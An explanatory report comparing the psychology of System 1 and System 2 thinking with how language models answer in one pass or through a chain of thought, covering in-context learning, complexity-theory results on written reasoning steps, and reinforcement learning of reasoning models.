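# System 1 and System 2 in AI: deliberate reasoning, rapid adaptation to feedback, and which one current models need

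## System 1 and System 2 in psychology, and the language-model terms the debate uses

System 1 and System 2 are psychologists' terms for two kinds of human thinking. System 1 is fast and automatic, as when someone sees that a face is angry. System 2 is slow and effortful, as when someone does long multiplication in their head. AI researchers now also use the terms to describe language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write text piece by piece. The terms come up in a dispute about AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions and reading the results. The dispute is over whether developers should work on longer deliberation before an action or faster adaptation to what happens after it. The answer depends partly on what the terms mean in psychology.

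### Fast and slow thinking

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized the names System 1 and System 2 in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In *Of 2 Minds*, a magazine excerpt from its first chapter, he asks the reader to look at 17 × 24. Anyone can see at once that this is multiplication and that 12,609 and 123 are silly answers, but it is much less obvious whether the answer might be 568. To find out, most people have to recall the method they learned at school, hold one partial result in mind while they work out the next, and add the two. Their muscles tense and their pupils widen, and the pupils shrink back when they reach the answer (408) or give up.

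System 2 activities need attention, so they interfere with each other. For example, it would be dangerous to work out 17 × 24 while turning left into dense traffic. System 1 covers what needs little or no attention: solving 2 + 2, reading the words on a billboard, completing the phrase "bread and …" and, for a chess master, finding a strong move. Much of this is also involuntary, since people who know a language cannot look at a word in it without reading it. Kahneman insists that the two systems are "fictitious characters" and that neither is located in any one part of the brain. "System 2 calculates products" is shorthand for the fact that mental arithmetic is voluntary, takes effort and is accompanied by dilated pupils.

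The idea predates the terms System 1 and System 2. Some psychologists modelled the mind as a network of associations, and others as a machine that manipulates symbols by rules. Sloman (1996), in *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning*, argued that people reason in both ways. When a shopper works out change, for example, sometimes the answer comes to mind and sometimes the shopper has to do the sum. The associative system follows similarity and closeness in time, while the rule-based system works on symbols with logical content and variables. As evidence, Sloman cited experiments in which people seem to believe two contradictory answers to one problem at the same time. Sloman wrote that rules can suppress the associative answer without completely inhibiting it. Kahneman gives a visual parallel, the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines have fins pointing in different directions.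 Someone who has measured the lines and knows they are equal still sees one as longer.

Gigerenzer and Regier (1996), in *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, replied that Sloman's distinction was too loose and that explicit models of each process would make it more precise. By then psychologists had about a dozen such theories, each with its own pair of names. Keith Stanovich used the generic labels System 1 and System 2 in a 1999 book to avoid favouring any one theory. Kahneman adopted the labels, crediting Stanovich and Richard West, who often worked together.

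The two kinds of thinking can give different answers to a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? Nearly everyone thinks first of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, then *x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10, so *x* is 5 cents. Checking the first answer takes seconds, but many clever people don't do it. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) cites Shane Frederick's research, which found error rates of about 50% at MIT, Princeton and Harvard, and 90% at somewhat less selective schools.

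In Kahneman's reading, System 1 supplies a default answer and System 2 lets it through. Psychologists call this kind of theory default-interventionist because deliberate thought either intervenes on the intuitive answer or accepts it. In Sloman's theory, both systems work in parallel and compete. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, object that the fast system would then have to wait for the slow one before any conflict could be settled. They also report that confidence tends to stop deliberate thought from intervening. People who feel sure of a first answer spend less time rethinking it, even on tasks where their confidence has no relation to their accuracy.

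### What defines the two types

By 2013 both Evans and Stanovich had stopped using the word "System" because, in their view, it wrongly suggested that exactly two systems underlie the two kinds of thinking. They argued that the automatic kind is a mixed collection that includes emotional responses, conditioning and well-practised skills. They returned to the older terms Type 1 and Type 2 processing. More importantly, they narrowed the definition. Earlier authors had drawn up long lists of paired properties, and readers took every pair as essential. Evans and Stanovich kept two pairs as defining and treated the others as correlates, which often accompany a type of processing but don't have to.

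| | Type 1 (intuitive) | Type 2 (reflective) |
|---|---|---|
| **Defining** | Makes no real demand on working memory | Loads working memory |
| **Defining** | Autonomous: runs whenever its trigger appears | Keeps suppositions apart from beliefs |
| Correlate | Fast | Slow |
| Correlate | Nonconscious | Conscious |
| Correlate | Biased answers | Correct answers |
| Correlate | Associative | Rule-based |

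Working memory is the small store in which people hold information while they use it, such as the 340 from 17 × 20 while they work out 17 × 24. "Cognitive decoupling" is Stanovich's term for keeping suppositions separate from beliefs, which lets people think through an imaginary case without coming to believe it.

The most important point for the rest of this report is that speed does not define the two types. Evans and Stanovich count the belief that fast thinking must be Type 1 among the fallacies of the popular version. Applying a rule through working memory is Type 2 processing, whether a person does it carefully or hastily and casually. They just as firmly reject the idea that Type 1 is the bad kind of thinking. It works well in what they call benign environments, which offer useful cues that people have practised on, but badly where familiar cues mislead or where someone has arranged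 them for profit, as advertisers and the designers of supermarket floors do.

Their best evidence for two types comes from experiments on belief bias. Participants judge whether a conclusion follows logically from its premises, and experimenters vary the conclusion's validity and believability separately. In one problem, the premises were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. The conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes is true but does not follow, yet 71% of participants accepted it. Only 56% accepted a valid argument with the unbelievable conclusion that some vitamin tablets are not nutritional, although 89% accepted an argument of the same form with a believable conclusion. Time pressure, or a second task that occupies working memory, makes people less logical and more swayed by belief. If these burdens only made the problems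 harder, one would expect more random guessing, which would reduce belief bias.

### Doubts about the theory

Osman argued in 2004 that the evidence for dual theories "is consistent with single-system accounts", and proposed one system in which kinds of reasoning differ by degree. Evans and Stanovich reply that the differences of degree are real but lie within Type 2, in how much effort a person puts into deliberate thought. This accounts for the continuum, but defenders of a single system can still describe an intuitive answer as the result of a rule that takes less effort, which people fall back on under cognitive load. Evans and Stanovich find this implausible, partly because brain imaging links intuitive and reasoned answers to different regions, and partly because only reasoned answers are associated with higher scores on intelligence tests.

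Keren and Schul (2009) made a simpler complaint, that the listed features don't always occur together. Conscious thinking can be fast, and automatic thinking can be accurate. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011) pointed out that six independent either-or features allow 64 combinations, while a strict two-system theory allows only two. Evans and Stanovich call this a straw man, since a distinction between types needs just one property that is necessary and sufficient. Their reply is logically sound, but if speed, bias and consciousness are only correlates, nobody can tell from a quick or wrong answer alone which type of thinking produced it.

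Wim De Neys's experiments partly support and partly challenge the standard account of System 1 and System 2. In two experiments from 2006, De Neys used the "Linda" problem, in which most people judge that a woman with a feminist-sounding past is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. Participants who made the mistake answered faster than those who avoided it, and a load on working memory sharply cut the number of correct answers. Ten years later, Bence Bago and De Neys asked people for an immediate answer and then let them reconsider. Many of those who ended with the logical answer had given it straight away. Jarrett (2016), in *Contra Kahneman, your mind's fast and intuitive "System One" is capable of logic*, reported this result and the accompanying "hybrid model", in which intuition can produce a logical answer as well as a tempting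 wrong one. Evans and Stanovich had already allowed that Type 1 processing can be right. The newer finding puts in doubt the usual order of events, in which a wrong intuition comes first and deliberate thought then corrects it.

### How fast thinking gets its skill

A correct intuition can come from years of practice. Kahneman (2011), in *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence*, observes that chess players find a strong move "in a single glance at a complex position". Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how professionals make decisions in the field, cite an estimate that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight, and that learning them takes a decade of serious play, or some 10,000 hours. They adopt Herbert Simon's definition, that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings back stored information, which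 contains the answer.

Kahneman and Klein give two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, and the person must get enough practice to learn them. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both. They could spot babies with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Interviewers identified the cues by going through particular cases with them, and a few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because a share's price already reflects whatever public information might have helped to predict it. Professionals can fail the second if they learn of their mistakes late or never. Kahneman thinks anaesthesiologists have a better chance of developing good intuitions than radiologists, presumably because a patient under anaesthetic reacts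 within minutes. *What Was I Thinking?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, gives Kahneman's requirements as prolonged practice and "rapid, unequivocal feedback".

Even quick feedback can teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and so spread the disease and made the predictions come true. People can also get accurate feedback and not change what they do. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman rated officer candidates by watching groups of eight haul a log over a wall. Every few months the officer-training school reported how the candidates had done, and the ratings were little better than blind guesses. The raters accepted the figures but went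 on rating with almost the same confidence.

Not all intuition takes 10,000 hours. Kahneman and Klein point out that a child learns to tell dogs from cats without seeing thousands of them. Still, what Kahneman describes is learning over many examples. The quick adjustment to a single piece of news falls on the other side of the theory. An attendant at London's Heathrow Airport reminds a visitor renting a car that people there drive on the left. The visitor can act on that one sentence immediately, but has to keep up an effort to go on doing so, and for this reason Kahneman puts it among the tasks of System 2. In the original theory, then, System 1 acts fast and learns slowly, and a writer on AI who uses "System 1" to mean rapid adaptation has changed the sense of the term. (How well either name fits a language model is a separate question.)

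### The machine terms

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are short strings of characters. A token is often a whole common word and sometimes a fragment of a longer word, a digit or a punctuation mark.

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the output of the layer before it. One run of the input through all the layers is a *forward pass*. When the model is writing text, each pass produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the layers again, so a fifty-token answer takes about fifty passes. Some models write no text and return a decision or a score from a single pass.

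The *weights* are the numbers that this arithmetic uses, billions of them in a large model. Training adjusts them in small steps over an enormous amount of text. Developers then normally freeze them, so answering questions does not change them.

The *context* is the text that the model can read at a given point, and it changes from moment to moment. It holds the instructions, the conversation so far, the results of any actions and any notes the model has written for itself. It has a maximum length. When a session ends, the context is lost unless software has saved it and restores it next time.

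A model asked for 17 × 24 can reply with only the number, which is a one-pass answer. Or it can first write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408. These intermediate steps are called a *chain of thought*. Each token the model writes becomes part of the context, so later passes can use it, much as a person uses a partial result on scrap paper.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model by having it attempt a task repeatedly. A checking program or another model scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it to make reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The training takes a large number of attempts, and developers normally finish it before they release the model.

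An *agent* is a model in a loop. Software gives the model a goal, the model writes an action such as a command to run, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the context before the model chooses its next action. If the result is an error message, it is feedback, but unlike a training score, it is added to the context without changing the model's weights. When the model reads the error and tries a different command, it is changing its behaviour through *in-context adaptation*. This change can last only as long as the message, or some note of it, stays where the model can read it.

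## What System 1 and System 2 can mean in a language model

Two recent guides to AI both divide models into System 1 and System 2, but they classify GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, differently because they define System 2 differently. One uses it for models that reason step by step before they answer, and the other for any model that generates text. Their writers would probably agree about what GPT-4 does. Other researchers apply the two terms to ways of learning, or to the small steps inside a chain of thought. All of these usages describe something real in a language model, but the names become misleading when people assume that the rest of the psychology applies too.

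### Written steps as System 2

Most writers on reasoning models use System 1 for one-pass answers and System 2 for answers that follow a chain of thought. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From System 1 to System 2*, put GPT-4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 under System 1, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 under System 2. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Test-Time Compute*, draw the line in much the same place. (Test-time compute is the computing that a model does on a question once its training is over.)

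Some of the best early evidence for this usage came from puzzles like the bat and ball. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) wrote 150 new ones, because the originals and their solutions were probably in the models' training text. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The tempting price for the camera is 40 cents, but the right one is 20. In another, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days. The tempting answer for when the cave is half full is day 30, but the right one is day 59.

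The researchers gave the puzzles to 500 people online and to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 onwards, later adding GPT-4. People got 38% right and gave the tempting wrong answer 55% of the time. The smallest models mostly failed to follow the question, and some of their right answers came from repeating whichever number appeared most often in it. A late version of GPT-3 followed the puzzles well enough to be misled, getting 5% right and giving the tempting answer 80% of the time. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 59% and GPT-4 about 95%, and both wrote out their working in most answers.

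Writing out steps accounted for some of the difference. When the prompt included "Let's use algebra to solve this problem", GPT-3 wrote out steps every time and its score rose from 5% to 28%. It gave the tempting answer in only 29% of cases, but it often made another mistake.

The same experiments also count against a simple version of the mapping. When the researchers told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer with no reasoning, ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before, and GPT-4 dropped only from 95% to 88%. GPT-3 improved without writing any steps when solved puzzles came before the question. On one type of puzzle, where the model only had to repeat a duration from the question, two solved examples raised its accuracy from 2% to 92%. On the bat-and-ball type, it needed 30 examples to reach about 78%. Hagendorff and colleagues describe this as improving the model's intuition.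 By Kahneman's standards it is an odd intuition, because it formed after a handful of examples and, with the weights unchanged, would have disappeared once the examples were removed from the context.

These results are now dated. GPT-4 answered almost every question on the test correctly on its own, and nobody outside OpenAI could be sure why. Hagendorff and colleagues guessed that the cause was more human feedback in training or exposure to similar puzzles. Developers have also changed how models come to reason. GPT-3 wrote out steps only when instructed to. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) accepts that language models could once fairly be said to deliberate only when prompted, but argues that reinforcement learning has since trained them to reason at length by default.

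GPT-3 and a hurried student may both answer "40 cents" in these tests, but this similarity in behaviour does not show what produced the answer. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), which studies whether small design choices steer AI agents as they steer people, calls the parallel "functional rather than mechanistic". For people, Evans and Stanovich could at least point to different brain regions and the effects of a load on working memory as evidence for two kinds of thinking. In a language model, the same layers and weights produce both the quick "40 cents" and every line of the algebra. A forward pass also takes roughly the same amount of arithmetic whether the next token is easy or hard, so nothing in a single pass corresponds to effort.

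Another weakness of the mapping is that it classifies whole models, but the difference is between individual answers. ChatGPT-3.5 came out well before the first reasoning models, yet 97% of its answers to the puzzles contained some written reasoning, and a reasoning model can reply with one word.

Some researchers who use the mapping acknowledge that it is loose. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) describes models that improve their answers by computing for longer, and calls this System 2 Thinking. It says that whether extra computation captures what psychologists mean by the term is "still actively debated", but defends the phrase as a useful umbrella term.

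Ji and colleagues define System 2 most broadly. Between System 1 and what they call strong System 2, they place weak System 2, which includes methods that adjust a model to new data while it is in use, for instance by updating a few of its weights or adding similar solved examples to its context. A model that reads two solved examples and then answers at once has more information but has not deliberated any longer, though they count this as slower thinking.

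### All text generation as System 2

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) starts from software engineers' need for quick decisions, such as whether an email is spam or which of five tools an agent should use. Language models generate even these decisions one token at a time, so Roitman classes them all, including GPT-4, as System 2. The guide reserves System 1 for decision models, which return a label, a score or a probability directly. Encoder models such as BERT, which Google introduced in 2018, are the oldest family of decision models.

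Roitman treats speed and accuracy as things to measure in a decision model, not as criteria for being one. A badly calibrated classifier therefore still counts as a decision model, but a language model that quickly writes a short structured reply does not. Roitman also calls the terms System 1 and System 2 a "conceptual analogy" and denies that the models work as human minds do.

This distinction is sensible for an engineer, since the two kinds of program need different amounts of computation and give different kinds of output, but it has little to do with deliberation. A language model that replies "Paris" to a question about the capital of France has written no intermediate steps, and if the word is a single token, it has run one forward pass, just as a classifier would. People can also produce words one after another without deliberate thought. Kahneman's list of System 1 activities includes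 completing the phrase "bread and …", which is very close to what a language model learns to do in training.

### System 2 as a chain of System 1 steps

The two guides can disagree about GPT-4 because each token in a chain of thought comes from a quick pass, while the whole chain takes many passes that build on one another. Sotala (2019) gave a similar account of human thinking in the LessWrong post *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, arguing that deliberate thought consists largely of automatic steps whose results pass through working memory.

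Sotala uses Kahneman's example of 17 × 24. Someone might begin by noticing that 10 × 24 is 240, which for many people comes to mind as automatically as 2 + 2 = 4. The deliberate part is keeping the 240 in mind, remembering the original problem and choosing what to work out next. Sotala thinks this follows from Evans and Stanovich's definition, although they don't say so explicitly.

Sotala goes through the first ten System 2 activities on Kahneman's list to show that arithmetic is not a special case. For example, a reader counting the letter *a* on a page recognises each *a* automatically and keeps the running total in working memory. Sotala relies mostly on introspection and is unsure about one of the ten activities, searching memory to identify a surprising sound.

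In a language model, a forward pass is the automatic step and the context is the memory. Hagendorff and colleagues describe ChatGPT's reasoning this way, and write that the model produces each next word without deliberation.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) explains human deliberation by analogy with language models, treating it as a long chain of thought. On this view, deliberation is a learned habit rather than the work of a separate System 2. A second task disrupts deliberation because it keeps interrupting the chain. Someone facing the bat-and-ball puzzle might have both 5 cents and 10 cents in mind, and would need the longer chain to settle on 5.

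The component view explains better than the others why written steps help. It also explains why System 2 reasoning can be wrong, since a chain of reasoning is only as good as its steps and the rules that link them. Sotala points out that a person could learn the rule "whenever you think of 2 + 2 = 4, answer 5" and apply it with full deliberation.

The parallel between a model's context and human working memory is weaker, because a context can hold a long document word for word. The view also doesn't specify which problems need a chain of thought, since that depends on the model. A model that has learned to multiply two-digit numbers in one pass can skip steps that another has to write down.

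### Slow learning in the weights, fast learning in the context

Some researchers connect the two systems with learning, because a model can also learn from what others put in its context. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) likens System 1 to model-free learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to rewards without building a model of its surroundings. It likens System 2 to planning at the moment of decision, and finds no single clear way to build both systems into an artificial agent. Reasoning models complicate the comparison, because model-free learning that rewards useful thoughts can apparently produce something like System 2 thinking.

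Psychologists who study learning have proposed one system that quickly infers rules and another that slowly absorbs associations. A neural network learns slowly when training changes its weights, but it can also pick up a new task from a few examples in its context, usually called in-context learning. In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) tested whether one network with both abilities could reproduce the findings that had led psychologists to propose two systems.

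One such finding is that when a simple rule separates two categories, people learn them better from blocks, with all the examples of one category before any of the other. When no simple rule separates them, people learn better from shuffled examples. In the human study the researchers worked from, both effects were modest, at about half and a third of a standard deviation respectively.

Russin and colleagues trained a small network on 32 labelled examples of items with two features, like the length and angle of a line. In the rule-like version, one feature decided the category, so short lines might be A and long ones B. In the "rotated" version, the category depended on both features together, which is hard to put into words. The network started from random weights and could learn only by changing them. An earlier version of the study, *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with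 In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (2024), reports that on the rule-like task the network got all of the study examples right when they were shuffled, but only 50% when they were grouped into blocks by category, because learning category B overwrote category A.

The researchers then trained a network on 12,000 similar tasks, all rule-like and with blocked examples, froze its weights and put new tasks in its context. When the rule was simple, it classified unseen items with 99.1% accuracy after blocked examples and 88.9% after shuffled ones. On the rotated version, the figures were 70.9% and 62.8%. When the researchers allowed the weights to change again, the network's many errors on the rotated task triggered slow learning, and accuracy on the study items was again higher with shuffled examples (100%) than with blocked ones (61.8%). On the rule-like task with blocked examples, the network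 made few errors, so its weights hardly changed.

A harder task tested whether the network could combine what it had learned. Each coloured animal had a place on a five-by-five grid, with its colour setting one coordinate and the kind of animal setting the other. After seeing 9 of the 25 combinations, a learner had to place the other 16. Among people, 47 of 58 succeeded after blocked examples and 36 of 60 after shuffled ones. The language models Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also did the task, with no special practice. The table shows their accuracy on the unseen combinations, with weights frozen.

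| | Rule-like, blocked | Rule-like, shuffled | Rotated, blocked | Rotated, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network after practice | 100% | 23.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama 2 | 93.9% | 83.0% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 96.3% | 78.8% | 0% | 1.3% |

The language model rows are more interesting, because the small network's advantage on blocked examples and simple rules came from the practice tasks the researchers chose. When they trained a network on rotated grids instead, the pattern reversed: the network learned quickly from rotated examples and badly from "rule-like" ones. So for these networks, a rule is any structure they have practised on. The evidence from GPT-3.5 is thin, at 80 answers per condition. Its advantage for blocked examples was not statistically significant taken alone, but Llama 2's was.

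The network also retained less when it learned quickly. When the researchers randomly hid some of the examples in its context, roughly as a second task might crowd a person's working memory, the network generalised less well, made more errors and took longer to learn. But the errors changed its weights more, and it remembered better when the researchers later removed the context. People also learn more slowly but retain more under a heavier memory load.

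The mapping from this study onto System 1 and System 2 is suggestive but has gaps. Russin and colleagues mention the pair as one of several related dualities, and they stress that the two kinds of learning are not separate systems in the network. A mapping based on how a model learns also classifies behaviour differently from one based on whether it writes out its steps. For example, GPT-3.5 placed the animals in a reply of at most seven tokens, with no chain of thought. As surveys of reasoning models use the terms, this is System 1, but the analogy with human learning puts it in the quick, rule-based system. Developers also normally freeze the weights before release, so almost everything a model learns after release falls on the fast side. The mapping therefore can't separate an agent that thinks for a long time from one that adapts well.

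The study is also relevant to the dispute over agents. Kahneman's System 1 acquires its skills slowly, and research on human category learning has found that the rule-based system is the one that learns quickly. A chess beginner, for example, learns how the knight moves from one explanation or a few examples. Sotala reports a similar observation by the psychologists Melnikoff and Bargh that people can learn some tasks either quickly through a verbal rule, or slowly and implicitly without being able to state what they have learned. So rule-based thought and rapid adaptation are not natural opposites.

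### Two questions in place of one pair

The terms System 1 and System 2 combine two questions about a language model. The first is whether it answers in one pass or through written steps, and the second is whether feedback changes its behaviour. "One pass" here means that the model writes no intermediate steps, although an answer of several tokens strictly takes several passes. Elicit, a company that builds AI tools for research, uses a similar two-question grid in its case for what it calls deliberate learning.

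| | Feedback leaves behaviour as it was | Feedback changes behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **No written steps** | A model gives the correct answer to a multi-step sum straight off | A user keeps cutting the model's long replies, and it begins to write short ones without remarking on it |
| **Written steps** | An agent reasons for pages and then repeats the command that has just failed | A model works out why its program crashed, writes itself a rule and follows it |

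The sum is hard to classify because the problem seems to call for System 2. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) applies the labels to tasks. A task is System 2 if the right answer requires a series of dependent steps, and System 1 if a model fails at it mainly for lack of knowledge. By that test, a multi-step sum is System 2 even when the model answers instantly. The grid covers only what the model did, which an observer can check by looking for written steps, and not what its layers computed. The model received no feedback on the sum, so we can't tell from this example whether it could have learned from any.

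The agent with the failed command is the opposite case. It reasons for pages, which easily meets the usual test for System 2, but it then repeats its last action even though the error message is in its context. Kahneman's officer raters likewise carried on much as before after receiving reports on their predictions. The agent belongs in this cell because its behaviour did not change, even if its chain of thought mentions the error.

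The model that picks up a user's habit has adapted without any visible reasoning, and its output doesn't state a rule. If the user cut or corrected its earlier replies, it has learned from feedback. If it merely matched the style of the user's messages, it adapted to its context but had no information about how its own earlier actions had turned out. Similarly, the solved puzzles that Hagendorff and colleagues gave GPT-3 and Russin and colleagues' animal examples show that examples in the context can change a one-pass answer, but they don't test whether a model learns from its own mistakes.

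The model that writes itself a rule combines reasoning with adaptation only if it then follows the rule. If it writes "check the file path before running the script" and then runs the next script without checking, it belongs with the agent that repeats itself. If it follows the rule, it may need to reason only once, because with the note in its context it can check the path next time without reasoning about it again. The same model can therefore move from one cell to another within hours.

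A change is also not always an improvement. The program may have crashed for a reason unrelated to the path, and the model may now follow a useless rule as faithfully as Sotala's imaginary person who answers 5 to 2 + 2. Only an agent's later results can show whether feedback has made it better.

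## What a long chain of thought adds

A language model that writes out its steps can solve problems that it gets wrong in a single pass, because each pass runs through a fixed number of layers (64 in the open model Qwen-2.5-32B). When each step of a calculation needs the result of the one before, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can do in one pass. A longer prompt gives the layers more to process in parallel but adds no layers. Writing down a partial result lets the next pass continue from it, so the calculation can have more steps than one pass allows.

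### An example: following pointers

Suppose a prompt lists eight links: A points to F, F to C, C to H, H to B, B to G, G to D, D to E, and E to K. The question is where you end up after following all eight from A. A model that writes its steps can look up one link per pass, writing F, C, H, B, G, D, E and finally K. Each lookup is easy, and a list of 800 links would only take more passes.

A model that has to answer at once must follow all the links inside its layers. If it followed one link per layer, 64 layers would allow at most 64 links. A method called pointer doubling is faster. The first round replaces each entry's link with one that leads two links ahead, so A now leads to C, C to B, B to D and D to K. The second round does the same with the new table, so each entry leads four links ahead, A to B and B to K. The third round covers all eight links from A to K. Following *k* links this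 way takes about log₂ *k* rounds, so ten rounds are enough for a thousand links.

Doubling requires the network to update every entry at once, including those that have nothing to do with the question. Each position in a language model can read only earlier text, so the trick works directly only if each entry comes after the one it points to. The model also has to learn the trick during training. Even so, we can't infer how many layers a model needs for a problem from the number of steps a person would take.

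### What the theorems prove

Computer scientists make this limit exact by treating a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, as a circuit. The class TC⁰ contains the problems, such as counting, that circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. In the class NC¹, which includes all of TC⁰, the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most computer scientists believe NC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ does not.

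Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, applied this to two school mathematics tasks, evaluating an expression with brackets and solving a set of linear equations, both modulo a prime so that only finitely many numbers could appear. They proved that, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic precision can give the answers directly at every problem size, even if its width grows polynomially with the size. Realistic precision here means that the number of digits in each internal number is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

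Feng and colleagues constructed a five-layer transformer of constant width that writes out a correct derivation for expressions of any length, and a four-layer one that does the same for equations. They attribute the advantage of writing out steps to "effective depth". Each written token becomes part of the input, so the whole calculation is as deep as the derivation is long. In their experiments, small transformers trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60%, while those trained on worked solutions learned the tasks and even handled inputs longer than those in training.

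How many steps a model needs is the subject of Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. Writing CoT(*t*) for the problems that a transformer can solve with *t* written steps, and *n* for the length of the input, they proved that

TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ SPACE(*t* + log *n*).

The left side means that *t* written steps are enough to imitate *t* steps of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. The right side means that a Turing machine with memory of about *t* + log *n* can solve anything the transformer can. The table gives the consequences.

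| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most what a computer can solve with memory of order log *n* |
| About *n* | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, and some more |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the class P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A few steps may therefore add almost nothing, and Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. The upper limits hold for any transformer with logarithmic precision. The positive results also assume idealised attention (the mechanism that lets one position read others), a small change in which positions it can read, and a slightly more general form of the usual normalisation.

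These theorems concern what a model could do with some setting of its weights as inputs grow without limit. They don't establish whether training will find that setting, or where the limit lies for a given model and an ordinary question. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculated that a related theorem would guarantee failure for a real 28-layer model only once the prompt reached about 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens. The theory explains why written steps can help, but experiments are needed to measure how much they help today's models.

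### Taking the chain away

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested the theory on a puzzle designed to resist shortcuts. An object can sit in 60 orientations, and the model must name its final orientation after a list of rotations carried out in order. Since the order matters, counting how often each rotation occurs doesn't help. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a model can do no better than guess in one pass on long lists.

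Small transformers that wrote the orientation after every rotation got every list right, up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as blind guessing (1.7%). Networks that had to track the orientation without a chain could do so for about 8 rotations with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. The number of rotations grows faster than the number of layers, probably because a network can combine neighbouring rotations in pairs and then combine the pairs, much as in pointer doubling.

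He and colleagues then gave the puzzle in words to the open Qwen3 models. The largest, with 32 billion weights, got 62% right for four rotations and 29% for eight when it could write a chain of thought, while no model got more than 3% without one. A lack of layers can't explain the failure at four rotations without a chain, since a two-layer network managed eight. More likely, these models have never learned to use an unfamiliar table of rotations in one pass, and a chain makes up for that missing practice, as it can for missing layers, by breaking the work into lookups they can already do.

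The researchers also erased the chains of open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME (an American competition exam), and forced an immediate answer. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. On MATH-500 the models still solved 13% to 33% of the problems. Bigger models solved more, but models of every size lost 52 to 60 points. A model that has learned to think first may do especially badly when it is cut off, so these figures probably overstate how much the chain adds compared with a model trained to answer directly.

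### How reinforcement learning makes the chains longer and better

Developers commonly train open reasoning models in two stages, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes. They first train the model to imitate long worked solutions, then apply reinforcement learning to problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass tests. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* describes the same order for one open-weight model.

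In the second stage, the model writes several attempts at each problem, and a program marks only the final answers, not the steps. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, an attempt's advantage is its score minus this average, which is +0.75 for a right attempt and −0.25 for a wrong one. The advantage sets how strongly training favours or discourages the tokens in that attempt.

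This is enough to strengthen useful habits. If the model makes a slip in the third line of an attempt and carries on, it will usually reach a wrong answer. If it makes the same slip in another attempt but checks the line and goes back, it has a better chance of being right, so training makes the tokens that started the check more likely. In the same way, training reinforces trying a second method after the first has stalled. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company saw its first convincing results from this kind of training in mid-2023, in a project called RLSlow. *OpenAI o1*, a set of notes on the reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, reports the company's claim that training taught the model to try strategies, recognise mistakes and refine its thinking. OpenAI did not publish the reward or the data.

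The same notes give a formula for a model that reasons before it answers:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ*z* *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) · *p*(*z* | *x*)

The probability that a model gives a particular answer to a question is the sum, over every chain of thought it might write, of the probability of that chain times the probability of the answer after it. Reinforcement learning can make a right answer more likely by making good chains more common. To test whether it also makes the chain unnecessary, He and colleagues used it to train small networks on lists of 32 rotations. The networks scored 71% to 80% with the chain but did no better than guessing without it. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning showed the same dependence on the chain on MATH-500.

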